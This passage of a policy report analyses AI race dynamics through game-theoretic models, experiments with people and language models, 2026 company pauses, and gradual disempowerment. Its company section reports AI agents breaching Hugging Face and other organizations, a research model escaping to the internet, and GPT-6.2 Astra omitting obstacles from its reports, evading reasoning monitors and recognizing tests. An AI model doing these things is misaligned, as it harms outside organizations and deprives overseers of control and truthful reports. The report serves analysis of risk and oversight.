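If the companies would have raced anyway, the hardening still helps. Racing for ten years at a hazard of 0.20 brings an 86% chance of disaster, and the hardening cuts that to 63%. If it was uncertain whether they would race without the hardening, it lowers the overall risk only if the chance that they would have raced anyway was above about 73%, which is 63 divided by 86. An adviser who is sure that the companies will race regardless should therefore welcome any cut in the hazard, but one who thinks they are about to agree on a slower pace has reason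 to worry about hardening.

If hardening also raises g, the speed of the safety threshold relative to full-speed development, to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls to 0.075. A hazard of 0.10 is above that cutoff, so pacing can return, although racing can also last. Firms give up less by pacing when the threshold moves faster, because they can develop at three quarters of full speed without taking any risk. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that faster safety progress favors pacing. Greater patience also favors pacing if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater danger that a long race would bring.

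A one-time improvement that raises the threshold without changing how fast it moves does neither of these things. At g = 0.5, a jump worth half a year of full-speed development lets both firms race safely for one year, because each year of racing closes the gap by that same amount. After that, they are back on the threshold with the same incentives as before. Much existing hardening may be of this kind, such as when a city installs one generation of filters and then stops.

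Permanent pacing at a hazard of 0.10 is impossible in this example even if firms could punish each other for past behavior, but they might still slow down for part of the time. Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium starting from a tie on the threshold is a permanent joint race only under an additional condition, which here would require r and λ to add up to more than 1.5. They add up to 0.6.

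### When rivals can hide their progress

A firm that has agreed to pace could develop faster in secret and reveal a new model only once it is far ahead. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A rival learns of the cheating only when the model comes out, and by then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. The cheater keeps that lead even if the rival starts to race.

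With the other numbers as before, hardening that lowers the hazard from 0.20 to 0.16 leaves it above the cutoff of 0.15, so the firms still prefer joint pacing. But the longest lag at which pacing can work falls from about 13 months to about ten weeks, so the firms need to see into each other's laboratories much sooner. If hardening instead left the hazard at 0.10 and raised g to 0.75, pacing could work with a lag of up to about 17 months.

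The lag does not matter at the extremes. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot pace permanently no matter how open they are, and at or above the higher cutoff, they can pace however long the lag is.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge raises the risk, but their teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so each firm has a reason not to speed up if it knows it would be caught. More openness probably helps if firms have already agreed on a pace, but without an agreement it may just show each firm how close its rivals are.

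### Safety that encourages risk

Even without competition, protection can lead people to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, provide especially strong evidence of the effect.

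The essay includes a model of one laboratory with no competitors. Outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the laboratory then chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). If the world survives, the laboratory gets C + k, where k is how much better its staff consider life without AI than a catastrophe. Multiplying the two and finding the best C gives

C = S − k,

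with no deployment at all if S is below k. The chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k = 0, the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work the outsiders do, because the laboratory responds to every improvement by deploying something more capable. If k = 1, doubling the safety work, S, from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. More safety work improves the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the staff consider life without AI worse than a catastrophe. At k = −1, the same doubling raises it from 22% to 29%.

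These results depend partly on the formula for survival, and the essay leaves open whether the effect is large for AI. The main objection in the comments is that developers can compensate for better safety by speeding up only if they are now holding back. For a laboratory already going as fast as it can, safety work is simply good. The author partly agrees, guessing that developers show little restraint today but could show much more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

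Competition gives companies another reason to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough that makes systems safer at any given level of performance also lets companies choose riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals. This can cancel the whole benefit, unless companies are already at a performance limit that would be very expensive to pass. Small safety improvements therefore help most when companies were already reckless, but only large improvements are sure to help when companies were being careful. Modeling Cooperation adds that cases where total risk rises depend on restrictive assumptions and are highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rivalry between states, similarly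 reports that when competitors are not using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

Adding hardening to Armstrong and colleagues' model, which they did not try, produces the same pattern. Suppose defenses stop a fixed share of the disasters a careless project would have caused, and the project then succeeds. For the five teams from before, with µ = 2, e = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the risk of disaster without defenses is 60%. If defenses stop one disaster in five, the teams cut their precautions so much that the risk rises to 68%. If defenses stop half, the teams take no precautions and the risk is 50%. If defenses stop nine in ten, the teams still take no precautions, but the risk falls to 10%.

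So hardening can make a race more dangerous before it makes it safer. In this example, defenses make the race safer only if they stop more than 40% of disasters. Beyond that point, every improvement reduces the risk, because the teams have no more precautions to drop. The best objection to worrying about risk compensation is that hardening may get well past such a point. The share of AI disasters that current defenses would stop is unknown, and it may be small for accidents in systems that a company itself runs.

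Hardening could also calm a race by making a rival's victory less frightening, which lowers e, the enmity between teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With the same five teams and no defenses against disasters, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. This matters most for states that fear a rival would use advanced AI to attack them. A company mostly fears losing customers and investors to its rival, which defenses such as air filters don't prevent. Defenses are therefore more likely to calm a race between governments than one between companies.

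### More companies, and less certainty

Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among more firms, which divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger fraction goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

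Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AI safer because each firm can do more safety work while also working on speed. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make AI less safe. A government that subsidized defenses by funding AI companies would therefore need to know how many serious competitors there were.

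Some of Fudenberg and Koh's other simplifications make pacing look harder than it may be. The firms in their model care only about profits, and a disaster matters to them only because it ends those profits. If firms also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Gan (2026) similarly argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that each laboratory bears only part of the hazard its speed adds.

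Other simplifications make pacing look easier. The model assumes that firms know where the threshold is, how fast it moves and how large the hazard is above it. Real companies can disagree about all of this because they don't know it, and one optimistic company may be enough to start a race. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate, g, whatever the firms do, whereas a real race can lower g by taking researchers and computing power away from safety. But the model also treats the disaster as total, so it leaves out smaller accidents that could frighten companies into slowing down.

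### How an adviser can tell which case applies

Nobody can measure α, β or the hazard precisely, but the companies' choices give some evidence about them. If a leading company slows down while its rivals keep going, it probably believes the hazard is above the higher cutoff. If it says it would slow down only if its rivals did too, that fits the range in which both outcomes can last, and the adviser's main job is to help the companies trust each other. If it would refuse to slow down even under a binding agreement it could verify, it probably believes the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and promises will not be enough.

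Public statements are weaker evidence than actions. Fudenberg and Koh note that several leaders of American AI companies supported a call in September 2026 to pace frontier development. Companies that prefer joint pacing would say this, but a company could easily say it without meaning it. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's point that companies may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

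Whether companies race depends on the hazard they believe they face. If defenses look twice as good as they are, companies may act as if the hazard were 0.10 a year when it is still 0.20, and ten years of racing then carries an 86% risk of catastrophe. Governments should therefore make modest claims about hardening, and advisers should ask companies what they assume the defenses would stop.

Another question is whether each new defense raises g or only lowers the hazard. A useful test is whether the defense improves as AI does. An automated system that uses each new model to find and fix software flaws might pass, while a stockpile of masks would not, although it may well be worth having. Estimating g directly is harder. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that proposals to pace AI promise to limit both danger and delay, and that both limits depend on how productive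 safety research is, which nobody knows. In its example, safety knowledge has to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings, to meet the ceiling. An adviser who cannot tell whether researchers will achieve two halvings or six cannot say with confidence which region the companies are in.

The adviser should count the companies close to the frontier and find out how long they keep new models private. A company falling behind deserves particular attention. In an experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development.

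Finally, the adviser can ask who pays when something goes wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) considers why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason it gives is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Public defenses could weaken that pressure on AI companies if they absorbed the damage and no one charged the companies for it. A city that pays for its own filters might therefore still charge a company whose AI made them necessary.

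## Racing in experiments and in company conduct

The race models assume that companies work out their best move and make it. Real decision-makers may be more cautious or more reckless, so an adviser should also look at behavior. Two experiments published in 2026 put people and then language models into a simple AI race. In the same year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work, though no agreement required them to.

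### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online game in which pairs of strangers played competing technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

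Only players who won or tied a race could lose everything they had earned in it to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The expected earnings in the table follow from these rules for a nine-round race. The last column shows what participants actually chose from the second round on.

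| Setback limit | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the 90% limit, two players who always choose Safe earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe. But either Safe player could raise their own expected earnings from 59 to 99 by choosing Unsafe once, which wins the whole prize at a 10% risk and leaves the rival with less than 9. At the 10% limit there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

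The participants reacted much less to the risk than one would expect from these numbers. The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often, but only by about eight percentage points.

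The rival's previous move mattered more. The researchers analyzed 2,888 choices made after the first round, and the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player with a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 66% chance after an Unsafe one. Safe choices can likewise encourage Safe choices, which fits the range in Fudenberg and Koh's model where each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. But the researchers found this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they treat it as an association because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

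The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the published coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

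The rules also gave lagging players a reason to take risks. A player who chose Unsafe throughout and still lost kept all the units they had earned, because only winners and tied players faced the setback. A lagging company would not be exempt if its AI caused a catastrophe.

An adviser should also be careful with the 56%. Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe paid more in every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of better pay. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the race models hurt everyone. A shared setback might have made players more careful, because they could have ruined a stranger, or less careful, because someone else would have borne part of the loss.

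### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models under the same rules. They compared the models' first five rounds with the human players', then trained a program to predict each later choice from the state of the race.

| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | What best predicted later choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
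| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The setback limit |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | The setback limit |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | The setback limit |

GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but it didn't respond to rivals the way people do. The models also varied much less from game to game than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the openings into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games fell into just two, both of which begin with a Safe move from each side. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10% limit and almost never at 90%, while people barely changed their choices.

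Pham and colleagues told some models how willing the executive they represented was to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no connection with how they played. If a company asked an AI system to plan its release dates, the amount of risk in the plan might depend mostly on the wording of the request.

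The experiments with models don't establish whether falling behind makes racers more likely to choose Unsafe. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, the copy in last place chose Unsafe 33% of the time and the leaders 20%. With a bold description, last place chose it 50% of the time and the leaders 63%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders' rate was higher simply because a model that often chooses Unsafe gets ahead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

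It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling the same game through a different story changed its share of Unsafe choices by as much as 34 percentage points, and whether the story had any effect depended on which letter stood for Safe. Simulated races between language models are therefore a poor guide to what executives would do, and better evidence of how those particular models respond to a prompt.

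### What companies did on their own

Company decisions involve much larger stakes than a £2 prize, but nobody can rerun them under different conditions. Some of their decisions in 2026 look like racing, and others look like restraint.

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race models predict, because the company's safety rule now depends on its rival's position.

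The new policy relies more on published goals with dates. One goal, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic says it met the goal on October 6, 2026. Such a goal commits the company to an effort, but missing it would not oblige the company to stop anything. Anthropic may revisit the question of speed. In its October roadmap, it promises a policy framework on the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

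OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. On August 18 the company said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

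The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, and by late October they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

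In late September OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorized and in telling them what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

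The successor, GPT-6.2, had a fault that sounds similar. The blog thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models. The card reports that the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI may have judged that the problem was smaller than in GPT-6.1, or that stronger safeguards made up for it. Competition may also have made another delay too expensive. The published results don't show which of these explanations is right.

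Anthropic also said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause will last six weeks, until January, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. The company has moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said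 that no incident had prompted the pause.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different position in September, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own model. If he is right, companies can each stop when they see a problem, without coordination.

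| Step in 2026 | Length | What came before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, August | Several weeks | Its models breached three organizations |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use, September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
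| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Seven weeks until the next Astra model | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November | Six weeks, may be longer | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August pauses came after harm to outsiders that investigators had traced to the company, and the September pause came after an escape that could have led to more. Each time, the company knew that others could blame it. The pauses are therefore a good reason to expect restraint after a break-in, but a much weaker reason to expect it when harm is slow and nobody can say which company caused it, as with gradual disempowerment. If a company's products took over a little more of a government's work each month, there would be no incident like July's to prompt a pause.

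Hardening could even remove some of the warnings. If Hugging Face's defenses had kept the agents out, it would have avoided the damage, but OpenAI might have felt less pressure to stop. Good defenses can record the attempts they block, so a government could preserve the warning by requiring organizations to report those attempts and having somebody trace them to a developer.

The pauses also cost fairly little. In the illustrative version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops completely for 11 days earns about 2% less profit than if it had kept going, and one that stops for six weeks earns about 7% less. Companies willing to accept those losses might still refuse a year-long pause, which is closer to what they would need if safety fell well behind.

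The two decisions made when no outsider had been harmed are therefore more informative. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and Anthropic delayed its releases two weeks after a rival had launched a stronger model. A profit-seeking company in a pure race would have done neither. But both companies were seeking investors and had reason to look responsible.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. His strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible, and job candidates, customers and the press then push other companies to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that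 it could set an example from second place. The experiments offer some support for both sides, since people copied a rival's Safe moves as well as its Unsafe ones, but they don't show which kind of example companies will follow when they see both at once.

### Signs of a race and how they mislead

An adviser can ask how many days pass between the end of a model's training and its release, and how many of those days outside evaluators get. If that time shrinks with each new model, the company is probably cutting corners to keep up. But automation can make testing faster without making it worse. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its own safeguards, and a system like that could do in days what used to take outsiders months. Long testing can also mislead, because a model that behaves well only in tests will pass a long one as easily as a short one. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more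 signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test. An adviser can also ask whether a test result has ever changed the company's plans, as one did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A pledge that depends on rivals, like the one in Anthropic's February policy, is another sign of racing. If several companies adopt such conditions, each can cite the others as a reason not to stop. However, the wording of a pledge is a poor guide to conduct. Anthropic's promise was weaker in November than in January, yet in November it held back its models without an incident to force it. The company had removed its earlier, stronger promise before it had to accept the full consequences of keeping it. A conditional pledge can also be a step toward an agreement if the company specifies what the rival would have to do and who would check. In a policy document, an offer to slow down if rivals do can look much like an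 excuse for not slowing down.

The gap between a company's best internal model and the best one it sells is harder to interpret. A company secretly running ahead will have a large gap, but so will one keeping a dangerous model off the market. A small gap may only mean that the company sells each model as soon as it can. The adviser should therefore find out what the company does with its best model before selling it. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use as well as training. A pause that covers only releases would let a company keep using its best model to speed up its own research. Internal use matters more now that OpenAI has, for the first time, released a model it rates "High" for AI self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra.

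The rival's last move was the best predictor in the human experiment, so an adviser could also keep a calendar of what each company did and what its competitors had done just before. OpenAI's November release would look suspicious because it came so close to Anthropic's stock-market debut. That would prove little alone, because companies that release models every few months will often do so near an important date for a rival. The two August pauses also came close together, but each company was dealing with its own incident, so neither was necessarily copying the other.

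Anthropic's January decision on whether to extend its release delay should be easier to interpret than most. By then GPT-6.2 Astra will have been on sale for about two months. If Anthropic extends the delay, it will be giving up business to a rival that has not stopped. If it resumes releases, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it finished the safety work or lost patience unless it has said beforehand what progress it was waiting for.

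## How delegation to AI can end human control

The companies that build AI compete with each other, and so do their customers. A hospital, bank or ministry that buys an AI system usually gets what it paid for. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many such purchases could together end human control of society, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system plots against anyone. People would permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them.

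A benefits office might let an AI system draft its decisions, and later let it approve nearly all of them. One such office does little damage, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which most institutions have done the same and each would be worse off if it stopped.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people some of what they want, though history has terrible exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People steer institutions on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and attention, so an institution that fails people badly runs short of something it needs. The researchers think this dependence does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

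In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP, a share that has barely changed in over a century. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and you have the money to buy it because somebody needs your work.

Governments need people as well. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Those that rely on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers will eventually have none left.

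AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to the tasks that were left. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to decide which sum to do. If AI can make that decision too, people have fewer tasks to move to. If AI did nearly all paid work, most income would no longer go to workers, governments would raise their revenue from AI profits, and machines could do much of the policing. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people, so people could lose out even if institutions did not become hostile.

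Competition penalizes organizations that keep people involved in decisions. A company whose managers review every investment will react more slowly than one that lets AI decide. AI systems also work around the clock, cost little to copy and need no minimum wage or sick leave. Expecting automation can itself speed it up. If students expect AI to do most translation, fewer will train as translators, and the shortage will make AI the sensible choice. Governments feel similar pressure when rival states automate their armies and administrations.

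AI would also act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from keeping people hooked on its product could use AI to find better ways to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can shift the problem between them. If AI takes people's wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on their taxes, so they would have less power to object if it stopped listening to them. Regulating AI-made culture likewise gives officials more power over what citizens see and hear, and giving voters more direct power leaves the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture. Companies that gain from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

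This part of the argument is plausible but less certain than the rest. Norway has drawn a large income from oil for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends somewhat less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and no country has yet needed them for almost nothing.

### Getting richer while losing influence

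Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be wealthier than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a rich economy.

Relative disempowerment could happen without anybody getting poorer. Suppose, using invented figures, that businesses in which people make the main decisions start with 90% of an economy and grow by 3% a year, while businesses in which AI makes those decisions start with 10% and grow by 8%. No business ever switches from one group to the other.

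| Years from the start | Human-run businesses | AI-run businesses | Human-run share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 25 | 188 | 68 | 73% |
| 50 | 395 | 469 | 46% |
| 100 | 1,730 | 21,998 | 7% |

After a century, the human-run businesses are 19 times as large as at the start, and their owners might see nothing wrong. But the supply of some things, such as land, doesn't grow with the economy. If both groups spend the same fraction of their income on land, the human-run businesses can afford 90% of it at first and only 7% after a century. Relative disempowerment can become absolute this way. People could have plenty of cheap entertainment and medicine while AI-run companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might gradually stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

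Modern tools have helped many Indigenous peoples in North America make more elaborate art and share their knowledge more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish but be marginal in a world where most culture is made by AI and for AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki score human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A low score describes the situation at one moment, and they count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. People could keep formal authority after losing their real influence. The score does not show how influence is divided among people, so a society could score well because a few of its members are very powerful.

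### Earlier versions of the argument

Christiano (2019) points out in *What failure looks like* that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel certain than to make them better informed. AI would widen the gap between these two kinds of goals by trying huge numbers of strategies. A police force that had to improve its statistics might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own very profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. Christiano doubts that there would be a clear moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

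In Christiano's account, these problems arise if researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators intend. He adds that some systems might seek influence for themselves and behave well until a crisis gave them a reason to stop.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) focuses on competition. In its main story, companies buy software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, and their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Eventually these companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water.

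Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the one who left soon catches up. Persuading or repairing a single company would not change the outcome, because competition would lead another to take the same step. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. The stricter countries then relax theirs as well or lose importance. By the time people want to shut the companies down, they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

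The last part of Critch's story, in which people die out, is the least convincing, because it requires governments to remain unable to act while water and air visibly run short. The earlier steps don't depend on this, and they resemble ordinary business decisions.

### Why hardening does not stop it

In these stories, as in Buterin's 2042 city, nobody has to break in. A manager signs a contract, a minister approves a pilot project, and a patient chooses the AI doctor because the human one has a three-month waiting list. Secure software may make such decisions easier, because a buyer who knows outsiders cannot tamper with a system has one less reason to hesitate.

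Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents whose actions combine unpredictably. Developers can deal with some other risks by withholding a dangerous capability, but people want the capability involved in this one. Chin therefore expects that most of the work will have to happen after deployment, focusing on how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

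Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. A single large sell order and the reactions of high-speed trading programs pushed down American stock indexes, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. The indexes recovered in less than half an hour. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years handing their work to the programs, so it shows how gradual adoption can lead to sudden failure. It illustrates lasting loss of influence less well, because the people who owned the programs could still switch them off.

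A country that feels safe from attack may automate its army more slowly, but its companies would still have to compete for customers and its hospitals would still have waiting lists, so both would still have reasons to delegate work to AI.

### What twenty reviewers can check

The usual safeguard is to have people review what the AI does. Suppose the benefits office employs 20 reviewers who each work seven hours a day and need five minutes to check a case. Each can check 84 cases a day, so the office can check 1,680. Suppose also that the AI gets 1% of cases wrong, the office picks cases to check at random, and reviewers catch every mistake in the cases they check.

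| Decisions a day | Share checked | Wrong decisions | Found by reviewers | Time per case if they checked them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 17% | 100 | 17 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 1,000 | 17 | 5 seconds |

The office still has 20 reviewers, and its procedures may call for human oversight. But at 100,000 decisions a day, 983 people get a wrong decision that nobody notices, up from 83. Checking every case properly would take about 1,190 reviewers. If the office instead tells its reviewers to sign off on everything, each case gets five seconds, so the signature means very little.

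Sampling is still useful. A random sample of 1,680 cases is enough to estimate the error rate to within about half a percentage point, whether the office makes 10,000 decisions or 100,000. If errors jumped from 1% to 5%, the reviewers would see it within a day. Managers can therefore use the sample to decide whether to keep the system, provided the office could run without it. Sampling does little for claimants whose cases nobody reviewed.

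The office could also have the AI flag the cases it is least confident about for review. If half the errors were among the flagged cases, the reviewers would find 500 a day instead of 17. However, the AI would then be choosing what people see, and mistakes it was confident about would never reach a reviewer. A sensible office would have its reviewers split their day between flagged cases and cases picked at random.

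### Would people resist?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble stopping this process. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they and other writers of gradual scenarios leave out much of what societies do when technology threatens them. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down, and they treat people largely as onlookers.

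Jedlička points to the Luddites, who destroyed power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it.

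Beliefs can also change the outcome. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. The expectation that AI will take control could likewise lead people to act early enough to prevent it. Jedlička calls a sharp social change of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any breakthrough in AI.

He also expects countries to differ. The European Union strongly protects workers, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Both might limit automation more than the United States does, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

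The criticism is partly fair. A smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment does look unlikely, and Kulveit and colleagues give little space to organized political conflict. But they do discuss attempts at correction, and they believe intervention is still possible.
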